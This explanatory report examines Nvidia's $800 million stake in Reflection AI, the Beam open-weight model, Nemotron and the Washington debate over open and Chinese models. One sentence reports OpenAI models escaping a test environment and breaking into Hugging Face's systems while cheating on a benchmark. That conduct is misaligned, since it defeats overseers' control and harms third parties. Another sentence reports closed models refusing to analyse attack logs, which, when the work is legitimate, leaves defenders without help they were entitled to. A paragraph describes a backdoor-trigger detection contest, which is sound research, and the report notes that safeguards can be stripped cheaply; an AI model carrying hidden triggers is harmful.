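# Why Nvidia backs Reflection AI and American open models

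## What did Nvidia back, and how did the deal come about?

Nvidia is a Californian company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Engineers first made GPUs to draw video-game scenes, which takes many small calculations at once, and AI models need much the same arithmetic in far larger amounts. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and is still its chief executive. In late 2025 the heaviest users of its GPUs were OpenAI, xAI and Meta, according to The Information, a technology news site. These firms want the chips for compute, meaning capacity to train and run models. A firm that does not buy chips can rent compute from a data-centre owner.

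Reflection AI is a far smaller company in New York. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two researchers from Google DeepMind, founded it in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Laskin had led reward modelling for Google's Gemini models, which means building the system that scores a model's answers as good or bad during training. Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Nvidia invested $800 million in the company in October 2025.

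The money was for building an open-weight model, which Reflection had not yet done. A language model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly sell closed models, which customers use through the developer's service and cannot download. The developer of an open-weight model (an open model, for short) publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented machines and modify it, within the terms of a licence. News reports usually call such models "open source", though the developer may keep much else private. Reflection planned from the start to publish its weights but withhold its datasets and training pipelines, according to eWEEK's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China’s AI Edge* (2025).

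### From coding agents to open models

Reflection spent its first year out of public view building coding agents, programs that take on a software task and write and correct the code with little supervision. It emerged in March 2025 with $130 million from Sequoia, CRV, Lightspeed and others, at a valuation of about $545 million, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch also noted that Reflection's coding agent, Asimov, ran on other developers' models. Lightspeed's March announcement discussed autonomous coding and a path to superintelligence but did not mention open models, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

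In August 2025 one of the founders flew to California to meet Huang. Someone familiar with the meeting told The Information that Huang encouraged the founder to adopt a new plan of developing models that others could download and modify.

Reflection made the plan public two months later, on 9 October 2025, when it announced that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, nearly fifteen times the March figure. The announcement, quoted by eeNews Europe, presented open models as an extension of the company's earlier work. Reflection said it had built a system for training large models and applied it to coding, and would now extend it to "general agentic reasoning", meaning many kinds of tasks that a model carries out over many steps. The company had about 60 employees. It promised a frontier model during 2026 and expected its revenue to come from large companies building products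 on its models and from governments that wanted AI systems under domestic control.

### Did Nvidia lead the round?

Accounts of the October round differ on whether Nvidia led it. Biswas, reporting for Reuters on the day, wrote that it did. eWEEK listed Nvidia first among eleven investors but named no leader. Some weeks later, The Information gave the most specific account, reporting that Nvidia invested $800 million of the $2 billion, by far the largest share, but "shied away from the title of lead investor".

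In venture capital, a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others then accept, and usually puts in the most money. Nvidia supplied 40% of the cash but declined to be called the lead. The Information's account deserves more weight than the Reuters brief because it gives the amount and directly addresses whether Nvidia was the lead. Nvidia can therefore fairly be called the largest investor, but not the lead without qualification. Some early accounts put Nvidia's contribution at only $250 million. That figure may date from a stage when Reflection was seeking a little over $1 billion, though this is a guess.

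Nvidia's $800 million bought a minority stake in Reflection, about 10% of the company if the $8 billion valuation included the new money and about 8% if it did not.

### How far the change of plan was Huang's doing

The account of the August meeting, which suggests that Huang came up with Reflection's strategy, rests on one unnamed person, and another report makes the timing less clear. Before the October announcement, The Information reported that Reflection was in talks to raise more than $1 billion for open models that would compete with Meta, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. One of them said the company had already raised most of its target. The founders had also told employees that they saw an opening to become the leading American provider of open models.

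The open-model plan must have been under way by September 2025 at the latest. It may have started before anyone flew to California, since startups rarely line up most of a billion dollars in a few days. But Nvidia's $800 million would by itself have covered most of a $1 billion target, so a quick decision by Huang could also explain the speed.

Laskin has given a different reason for the change. "DeepSeek and Qwen and all these models are our wake-up call," he said in remarks that eWEEK quoted, warning that otherwise somebody outside America would set the world's standard. (Qwen is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.) This is surely part of the explanation, but the timing doesn't fit it very well. R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, two months before Reflection's backers introduced it publicly without mentioning openness. Either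 the founders took some months to reach that conclusion, or something else persuaded them, and Huang's encouragement is a reasonable candidate.

Even the unnamed source claimed only that Huang encouraged the plan, and his visitor may already have been leaning towards it. Huang's part in funding it is much better documented. Reflection had $130 million and an agent that ran on other developers' models, so it could not train a large model of its own until it had the $2 billion to try.

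### What the money has produced

Investors raised their valuation of Reflection well before it had a model to show. In March 2026 it raised roughly $2.5 billion more at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion (the company's value before the new investment). The amount raised comes from FutureSearch. The valuation is better supported, because Reflection AI's list of press coverage includes an April CNBC interview in which its chief executive confirmed it. FutureSearch named a JPMorgan investment programme among the reported participants but did not mention Nvidia, so it is unclear whether Nvidia added to its $800 million. If Nvidia kept its existing stake and bought no more, that stake was worth between $2 billion and $2.5 billion on paper at the new price.

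Reflection first aimed to release its model in early 2026, but from February its managers said only that it would come later in the year. In July 2026, The Information reported that the company, by then about 230 people, had still released nothing and was "falling further behind a growing list of rivals". One of those rivals, Thinking Machines Lab, the American startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open model, Inkling, that month. Reflection's model was delayed partly because the main block of training compute, which the company rents from SpaceX, came online only in June. In August, FutureSearch estimated a one in ten chance that Reflection would release its flagship model by 15 October.

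Reflection unveiled the model, Beam, on 5 October and let a limited group try it. It released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*; Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October under stricter terms, which require a company with more than $20 million in revenue to get a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. Along with Beam's weights, Reflection published code for customising the model, tools for measuring how customisation affects its abilities and safeguards, and compressed versions that run on less powerful hardware with some loss of quality.

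Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.) This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into many small sub-networks, the experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. All the parameters have to be ready for use, so the total determines how much memory the model takes up. The active number roughly determines how much computation each token needs. Marshall calculated from the active counts that Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, needs about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam.

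All the training Reflection has described ran on Nvidia hardware. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's figures. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training system rewards good results, then took another four weeks on 10,500 GB300s and produced more than 100 million attempts.

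During this second stage Reflection also penalised Beam for using more tokens than it needed. Antonoglou told Marshall that a naive version of the penalty backfires because the model "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for the model to learn to solve tasks in few tokens. The aim was to lower the cost of each task. In Marshall's example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug costs 3 cents a fix, while one priced at $2 that needs 10,000 costs 2 cents.

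On ability, Beam trails the best Chinese models, and Reflection's own results are enough to establish it. Park (2026), in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*, a post on the Korean forum for the programming library PyTorch, copied out the company's comparison tables. These are the scores for coding, tool use and search against Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai in Beijing:

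| Test | Type of task | Beam | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 44.4 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2-Hard | software engineering | 77.2 | 88.2 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 80.1 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| AutomationBench | tool use | 37.0 | 46.7 | 48.2 |
| MCP Atlas | tool use | 78.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| tau3 banking | tool use | 38.0 | 37.1 | not reported |
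| BrowseComp | web search | 77.4 | 91.2 | not reported |
| DeepSearchQA | web search | 80.1 | 95.0 | not reported |

Beam wins only the banking test here, by less than a point. Some of the gaps are modest, as on MCP Atlas, but Kimi K3 scores about 50% higher on DeepSWE. Reflection conceded that Kimi K3 was ahead on raw capability and chose to compare Beam with GLM-5.2. Beam closely matches that July model (44.4 against 44.0 on DeepSWE, 80.1 against 81.0 on Terminal-Bench), but Z.ai had already replaced it in August.

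Reflection responds that Beam is efficient. It said that Beam equals GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the compute, though it described that figure as an approximate comparison, not a measurement. Early indications from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the general idea some support, suggesting that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models at its level. But Reflection's chart of scores against tokens left out DeepSeek, the Chinese developer with the strongest reputation for efficiency. Beam's selling point is what it can do for its size, yet DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which is about as large, beats it on seven of the nine tests for which Reflection gave both scores, by Park's count. On Terminal-Bench the margin is more than ten points.

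Beam looks better against Western open models. It scored 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 77.6 for Inkling and 70.7 for Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra. On Terminal-Bench, it beat Inkling by more than 16 points and the Nemotron model by nearly 24. However, Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model.

Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines many tests, and ranked tenth among open models, according to FutureSearch. The leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. FutureSearch gave Reflection an 11% chance of holding first place at any point before 2028, and said that first models from new laboratories almost never top such rankings. The Information had reported that Reflection planned to release a larger model in early 2027. Nvidia was reportedly in talks that same October to invest more in Reflection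 or buy it outright.

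## Why does Nvidia want open models, and why American ones?

Huang made much of his case in early 2025, while disputing the idea that a cheap, capable model was bad for Nvidia's business. When DeepSeek released R1 that January, investors heard that the company had used cheaper, less powerful chips and feared that American firms would cut their GPU orders. Their selling cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion. Nvidia replied that inference, the running of a trained model, also needs large numbers of its GPUs. In February, as Nolan reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (2025), Huang added that investors had pictured AI as pretraining followed by inference and had overlooked the compute needed to teach a model to reason. He was delighted that R1 was open and called the worldwide excitement about it "incredible".

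Huang was blunter in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, priced well below the leading American models, and chip shares fell again. Five days later, Huang told Mike Allen of the news site Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used," according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He called the Chinese models excellent and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. He said it was a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor, because a company can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. He also saw "zero possibility" of China driving American AI companies out of business, since many users would keep paying for the convenience and stronger performance of closed models.

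On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, writing that open models "enable sovereignty" and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Reflection itself. They asked policymakers to expand startups' access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter is about American leadership but does not mention China. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 200 names, including Amazon and Nvidia's rival AMD but not Anthropic.

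Huang's latest statement is more guarded. On 1 December, shortly after Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive, he told House members in a private session that Americans should be able to use both open and closed models. He said the models should first undergo rigorous evaluation, carry appropriate safety protections and comply with American law and national security requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*. In July he had wanted developers to secure powerful models through testing and quick fixes instead of restricting access at the outset. The audience may explain some of the change, since members of both parties were questioning him that week about Nvidia chips smuggled into China. The two House chairmen who interviewed him later accused him of "willful blindness" about national security (House Select Committee on China,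 2026, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*).

Of these statements, only Huang's remarks on DeepSeek came before the Reflection investment. His later remarks closely match them, which suggests a settled view, but he was not explaining the deal in any of these statements.

### How cheaper models could sell more chips

Nvidia has a commercial reason to want open models. Models and chips are complements, so chips become more valuable when models get cheaper or better. The developer of a closed model is its main seller and can charge well above the cost of running it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any firm with enough GPUs can offer the same model, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of the compute. People use AI more when it is cheaper, including for jobs that were not worth doing before, and all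 of that use needs chips. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Huang as saying, "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

Quiroz-Gutierrez also gave the prices of three models in July 2026, per million output tokens (the tokens a model writes). Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most advanced public model.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for $1,000 | Multiple of Fable 5 |
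|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (closed) | $50 | 20 million | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $15 | 67 million | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | $0.87 | 1,149 million | 57 |

Buying more tokens raises demand for compute, and so for chips, only if the number of tasks grows faster than the compute needed per task falls. Suppose a customer moves the whole $1,000 from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4, which buys 57 times as many tokens, and each task takes the same number of tokens. If V4 needs a tenth of the compute per token, the customer uses nearly six times as much compute as before. If V4 needs a hundredth, the customer uses over 40% less. A customer with a fixed amount of work would not need the extra tokens and would keep most of the $1,000.

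Whether Nvidia gains from a price cut also depends on why the price fell. If a developer halves its price because its model needs half the compute, a customer who keeps spending $1,000 gets twice the tokens from the same amount of compute, and Nvidia gains nothing. If the developer instead halves its price by giving up profit, the same $1,000 pays for twice the compute. Open weights put pressure on that profit, which gives a chipmaker a particular reason to like them. For Nvidia to gain from greater efficiency, people must respond to lower prices by spending more on AI in total.

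So far Nvidia's sales partly support his view. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, and its finance chief said demand for AI infrastructure still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes. Nearly two years of cheap Chinese models have not caused the collapse that investors feared in January 2025. They may not have caused much of the growth either, because much of the demand comes from developers of closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that a win for open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers. Nvidia would then rely on many smaller buyers to replace any orders it lost from the large ones.

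### Why pay for an American model?

If Huang is right, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already increase Nvidia's chip sales, and Nvidia did not have to spend $800 million to get those models. Nvidia has at least four possible reasons to pay for an American alternative anyway.

One reason Nvidia wants American open models is competition from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that makes its own AI chips. A Chinese model helps Nvidia only when it runs on Nvidia's hardware, and developers tune models and their software to particular chips. If the best open models came to run best on Huawei's chips, their users would have a reason to buy from Huawei. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* argued that Nvidia's own open models give Western companies an alternative to Chinese ones and keep users on Nvidia hardware. The same reasoning extends to Reflection, which trained Beam on Nvidia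 GPUs. The Decoder cited a report that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips. It also cited reports that DeepSeek was still using Nvidia chips and that an earlier attempt to switch had failed because of unstable performance and immature software.

Journalists and analysts make the argument about models, but Huang has made a closely related one about chips. In May 2026 he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and he blamed American export controls for pushing Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers (eWeek, 2026, *Jensen Huang*). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that American chip policy risks conceding developers and technical standards to China (as summarised by The Transcript Desk, *Jensen Huang*). In testimony prepared for the House in December, he called for the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology" (Alois,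 2026, *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*).

Huawei threatens Nvidia in China, where Nvidia has already lost most of its business, and in third countries that could buy from either side. It is less of a threat in America, where sanctions on Huawei mean that a company running a Chinese model in a data centre will almost certainly use chips from Nvidia or another American designer. Even Kimi K3 probably depended on Nvidia chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had likely used them to train its models. As far as Huawei explains the Reflection deal, then, the deal makes most sense as insurance. It would protect Nvidia only if foreign customers chose the American model, and Beam trails the best Chinese ones.

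Some of those customers are governments that want AI systems under their own control. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not depend on a foreign company to keep the service going. It also has to buy or rent those machines, which benefits Nvidia. Huang came closest to giving this reason himself when he said that open models enable sovereignty. Reflection was also counting on such governments as customers.

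But sovereignty is a better argument for open models than for American ones, because a government can also download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. China is courting the same governments. A week before Huang's post, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. The day before that speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese models also have a head start with developers. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Luong argued that wide adoption leads to faster improvement, which leads to more adoption. Without a good American open model,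 a government that wanted control would have little reason to look beyond the Chinese ones.

A third possible reason is that American banks, defence agencies and other cautious customers avoid Chinese models whatever their quality. This is an inference about the market, and Huang has not argued it. It also conflicts with his claim that the fear of backdoors is a misconception, since customers who believed him would not need an American substitute. A congressional investigation published in November 2026 found that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy, but the three companies it examined closely were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None of the three is a bank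 or a defence contractor, which is consistent with a market where only cautious customers avoid Chinese models, but three companies are too few to establish that.

The remaining reason is that Washington might restrict Chinese models. If it did and no good American open model existed, many users would have to return to closed models or use less AI, and Nvidia would lose much of the extra demand that Huang expects from cheap models. Huang acknowledged this danger when Axios asked whether he feared that the administration would overcorrect, and he said yes (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*). He has not publicly presented Reflection as protection against it, though the events of 2026 made such protection look prudent.

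### Washington's search for an alternative

The Trump administration has been divided. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has publicly championed open models, but in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over what he called "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to develop Kimi. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the White House had also reportedly considered making American companies that used Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. In response to the accusation of theft, Huang said that learning from other sources of knowledge "is fundamental to intelligence", but that companies that break contracts or violate privacy should face consequences.

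Startups lobbied against restrictions on Chinese AI models because many had built their products on them. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes one founder as saying, "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die."

Congress has put more effort into finding a replacement. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 20 November, two House committees published their investigation of Airbnb and the others, which they had begun in April and which drew on company documents and classified briefings (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American systems, while the United States lacked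 a competitive open model "at the price and performance the market demands".

That finding came five weeks after Reflection released Beam's weights. It is a discouraging assessment of the American models then available, but it also comes close to describing the product Reflection is trying to make. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

The chairmen compared Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that models could be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warned that Chinese models might not stay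 cheap, because their developers were running at heavy losses with state support and some new licences already required large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model's weights keeps them even if the developer raises its prices, though it may lose access to later versions. The political direction matters more to Nvidia than the quality of the analogy, since restrictions on Chinese models and support for American ones would both make a company like Reflection more valuable.

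### The case against open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned Washington about Chinese open models and accused Chinese rivals of copying capabilities from their systems. Semafor reported that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a cheap substitute for their closed models threatens them directly. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, and this is as true of Nvidia as of its critics. But OpenAI signed the July letter and Anthropic did not. A company can object to open models because they are Chinese or because they are open, and an American open model addresses only the first objection.

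Huang's reply on Chinese models addresses part of the worry, because downloaded weights cannot send data to Beijing by themselves, and a company that runs them in a sandbox controls what they can reach. But fewer companies can run the models themselves than Huang implied. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for almost any ordinary business to run, so most users will rent access, often from its Chinese developer, according to State of AI's *Jensen Huang Is Arguing Against Every Locked Door in AI, Including Anthropic's* (2026). An American company could host it instead, and would need many GPUs to do so.

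A subtler kind of backdoor would survive the download, because someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears in its input. The trading firm Jane Street spent about 20,000 GPU hours training backdoors into three language models and challenged the audience of Patel's podcast to find the triggers. Contestants found some clever methods, but nobody solved all three. The contest shows that inspection can miss hidden behaviour, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has planted a backdoor. The House committees were similarly concerned that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ in behaviour and security.

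The objection to openness itself applies to every country's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because a developer cannot revoke or update weights once it has released them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, which the House committees estimate would cost a few thousand dollars of compute for the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. An American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

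Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that relying on only a few closed models creates a few points of failure. An incident that same month supports their argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

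The incident shows that closed models can do harm and that open ones can help to repair it. It doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because OpenAI could still restrict or retrain its models afterwards. The defenders' argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where the model that finds a flaw can often help to fix it. It is weaker for dangers such as biological weapons, where a defence may take far longer to build than an attack. Huang's December conditions call for evaluation before a model is used, which helps if the evaluators find the problem in time. If they miss it, Reflection can't recall Beam, just as Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.

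## Why fund Reflection when Nvidia builds its own open models?

Nvidia was publishing open models before Reflection existed. It released the first model in its Nemotron family in 2023 and has since built a range of them, all free to download, so an outside developer was never its only source of American open models. But Nvidia concluded in early 2025 that American open models were far behind China's best, according to Park Ji-eun's 2026 article in the Korean outlet iNews24, *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*. Huang met Reflection's founder some months later, and Nvidia has since put money into both its own models and other companies'.

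### Nemotron so far

Nvidia announced the current generation, Nemotron 3, in December 2025 in three sizes: Nano, Super and Ultra (Nvidia, 2025, *NVIDIA Debuts Nemotron 3 Family of Open Models*). All three are mixtures of experts, like Beam. Nvidia released Nano the same day. Super and Ultra followed in the first half of 2026, both somewhat larger than planned, and Nvidia has since added two 3.5 models.

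| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | December 2025 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | first half of 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | up to 50 billion (as planned) | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | August 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 9 billion | 2026 |

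Along with the weights for Nemotron 3, Nvidia released three trillion tokens of new training data, the software it uses for reinforcement learning, and a set of practice environments for agents. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Super also came with its training recipes. An outside developer can study what went into a Nemotron model and repeat parts of the work. Nemotron is more open than Beam, because Reflection keeps Beam's datasets private.

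Nvidia's smaller models have done well for their size. DeepLearning.AI called Super the first American leader among open models since Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, mainly because of its speed. Ultra has done less well. Park Ji-eun reported that it ranked near the top of the American open models but below the best Chinese ones, and Beam, released four months later, clearly beat it in Reflection's own comparison. Ultra and Beam are similar in total size, but Nvidia planned Ultra with up to 50 billion active parameters, against Beam's 23 billion. If the released Ultra is close to that plan, Beam scores higher with about half the compute per token.

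Nvidia is developing its own family of models, Nemotron 4, to compete with other open models. In August 2026 The Information reported, citing people working on the project, that the largest version would have at least a trillion parameters and might be ready by late autumn. Nvidia did not confirm the details, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December Nvidia announced in a press release that the first member of the family would be Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027 and designed to generate tokens five times faster. Ultra, the largest, will come after Super, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (2026). Ultra is likely the trillion-parameter model, and if so, it has missed the date its builders hoped for. Until Ultra is released, Reflection, which Nvidia partly owns, has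 the stronger large model.

### What Nvidia gains by building

Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president of generative AI, explained the spending on Nemotron by saying that "every company and every country needs accessible frontier open models" and that they need a foundation they can rely on "from one generation to the next". Companies such as Meta and Alibaba may not provide that continuity, because they can stop publishing weights or attach stricter terms whenever it suits their business. Nvidia can't prevent this, but with its own models it can make sure that some open models keep coming.

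Building models also lets Nvidia fit them to its hardware. It trains Super and Ultra in NVFP4, a four-bit number format that its Blackwell GPUs can process directly. Developers more often train in 8 or 16 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and move through the chip faster, but they are less precise, and a training run can go wrong if rounding errors build up. Nvidia says its method avoids any loss of accuracy. Customers need recent Nvidia chips to get the full benefit. Nvidia's engineers also learn what the format can do by training a large model with it.

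Park Ji-eun pointed out that a few large AI companies and cloud providers account for much of the demand for AI computing, and that some of them are designing their own chips. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, four direct customers supplied 61% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025 (22%, 15%, 13% and 11%). Direct customers include manufacturers and distributors that sell to others, so these four may not be the final users. Still, Nvidia has good reason to want thousands of smaller businesses running models themselves.

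### What the $26 billion covers

WIRED, citing a financial filing, reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years building open-weight models. If the figure is right, Nvidia's investment in Reflection is about 3% of what it is spending on its own models.

WIRED's figure almost certainly comes from the same quarterly report, where Nvidia lists $26 billion of "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments". Nvidia was due to pay $1 billion by January 2026, then $6 billion, $6 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion over the next four fiscal years, and the last $4 billion in fiscal 2031 or later. Both the amount and the period match those WIRED reported.

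These commitments are contracts to rent computing capacity from cloud companies. Nvidia expected to use the capacity for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its service offering computing to others. Its research includes chips, robotics and self-driving software as well as language models, and the note on these contracts does not mention Nemotron or open models. Nvidia may pay less than $26 billion, because its obligation shrinks if the cloud companies sell some of the capacity to other customers.

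The total also changes too quickly to be a five-year budget for models. It had been $12.6 billion one quarter earlier, according to the finance chief's commentary on the results, which Boardroom Alpha reproduced. It was about $27 billion in January 2026, and GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts it at $29 billion by July. In one known deal, Nvidia rents 10,000 of its own GPUs back from the cloud company Lambda, as Techstrong.it reported.

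Some of the money goes to models, since Nvidia is training the base model for Nemotron 4 on DGX Cloud, but the filing doesn't include the amount. Even if all of it went to models, the sum wouldn't be a complete model budget, because it leaves out salaries and Nvidia's own data centres. The safest description is $26 billion of rented computing, part of it for open models. That part could still be large. If a quarter of the $6 billion due in fiscal 2027 went to open models, that would be $1.5 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia put into Reflection.

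### Building, backing and buying

Nvidia has sought help with Nemotron from companies it might otherwise compete with. *NVIDIA Launches Nemotron Coalition of Leading Global AI Labs* (Nvidia, 2026), published in March, names eight founding members, including Reflection, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Cursor. They are to contribute data, tests and expertise to a shared open model, which will become the basis of Nemotron 4, while continuing to develop their own products. The coalition is one way for Nvidia to learn early what developers need. Cursor, for example, promised to provide performance requirements and test data from real use of its coding tool.

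Reflection's role in the coalition looks small. Nvidia chose Mistral as its partner to develop the base model, although it had invested in Reflection only five months earlier. It described Reflection's contribution only as "work by Reflection AI to build dependable open systems". In his launch statement, Laskin discussed openness as an American value and did not mention any particular data or technology. Reflection was trying to finish Beam at the time, which may be why it promised so little.

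Investing in Reflection gives Nvidia a second attempt at a strong American model, made by a separate team and mostly with other people's money. If Nemotron 4 disappoints, Reflection may do better, and if Reflection becomes valuable, Nvidia's stake does too. But as a minority shareholder, Nvidia can't decide what Reflection builds or when it releases its models, and Beam came out months late.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 16 times its investment in Reflection. The deal is Nvidia's largest purchase in this area, but it doesn't include a frontier model. The Hugging Face site hosts Beam, Nemotron and the many models derived from Qwen. Owning it would let Nvidia see which models people choose and make all of them, including Chinese ones, easier to run on its chips. Nvidia could not do this by training another Nemotron or owning a tenth of Reflection.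 But the site is valuable because developers of every kind use it, and some might leave if they thought Nvidia was favouring its own models or hardware.

### The takeover talks

On 10 October 2026, five days after Reflection unveiled Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) lists two other options from the FT's report: supplying more chips, or an acqui-hire, in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company. The FT's sources said an agreement could come within weeks but the talks might also fail.

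Bloomberg's account was more modest. Its source described a larger investment or an offer of computing power, and said the two sides had not agreed on terms. According to Reuters, in *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), Reflection declined to comment and Nvidia did not immediately respond.

No outcome had become public by early December. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage on 30 November, but it is a blog post based on the FT's and Bloomberg's reporting, so it is weak evidence that the talks were continuing. Eight weeks is longer than the FT's sources seemed to expect.

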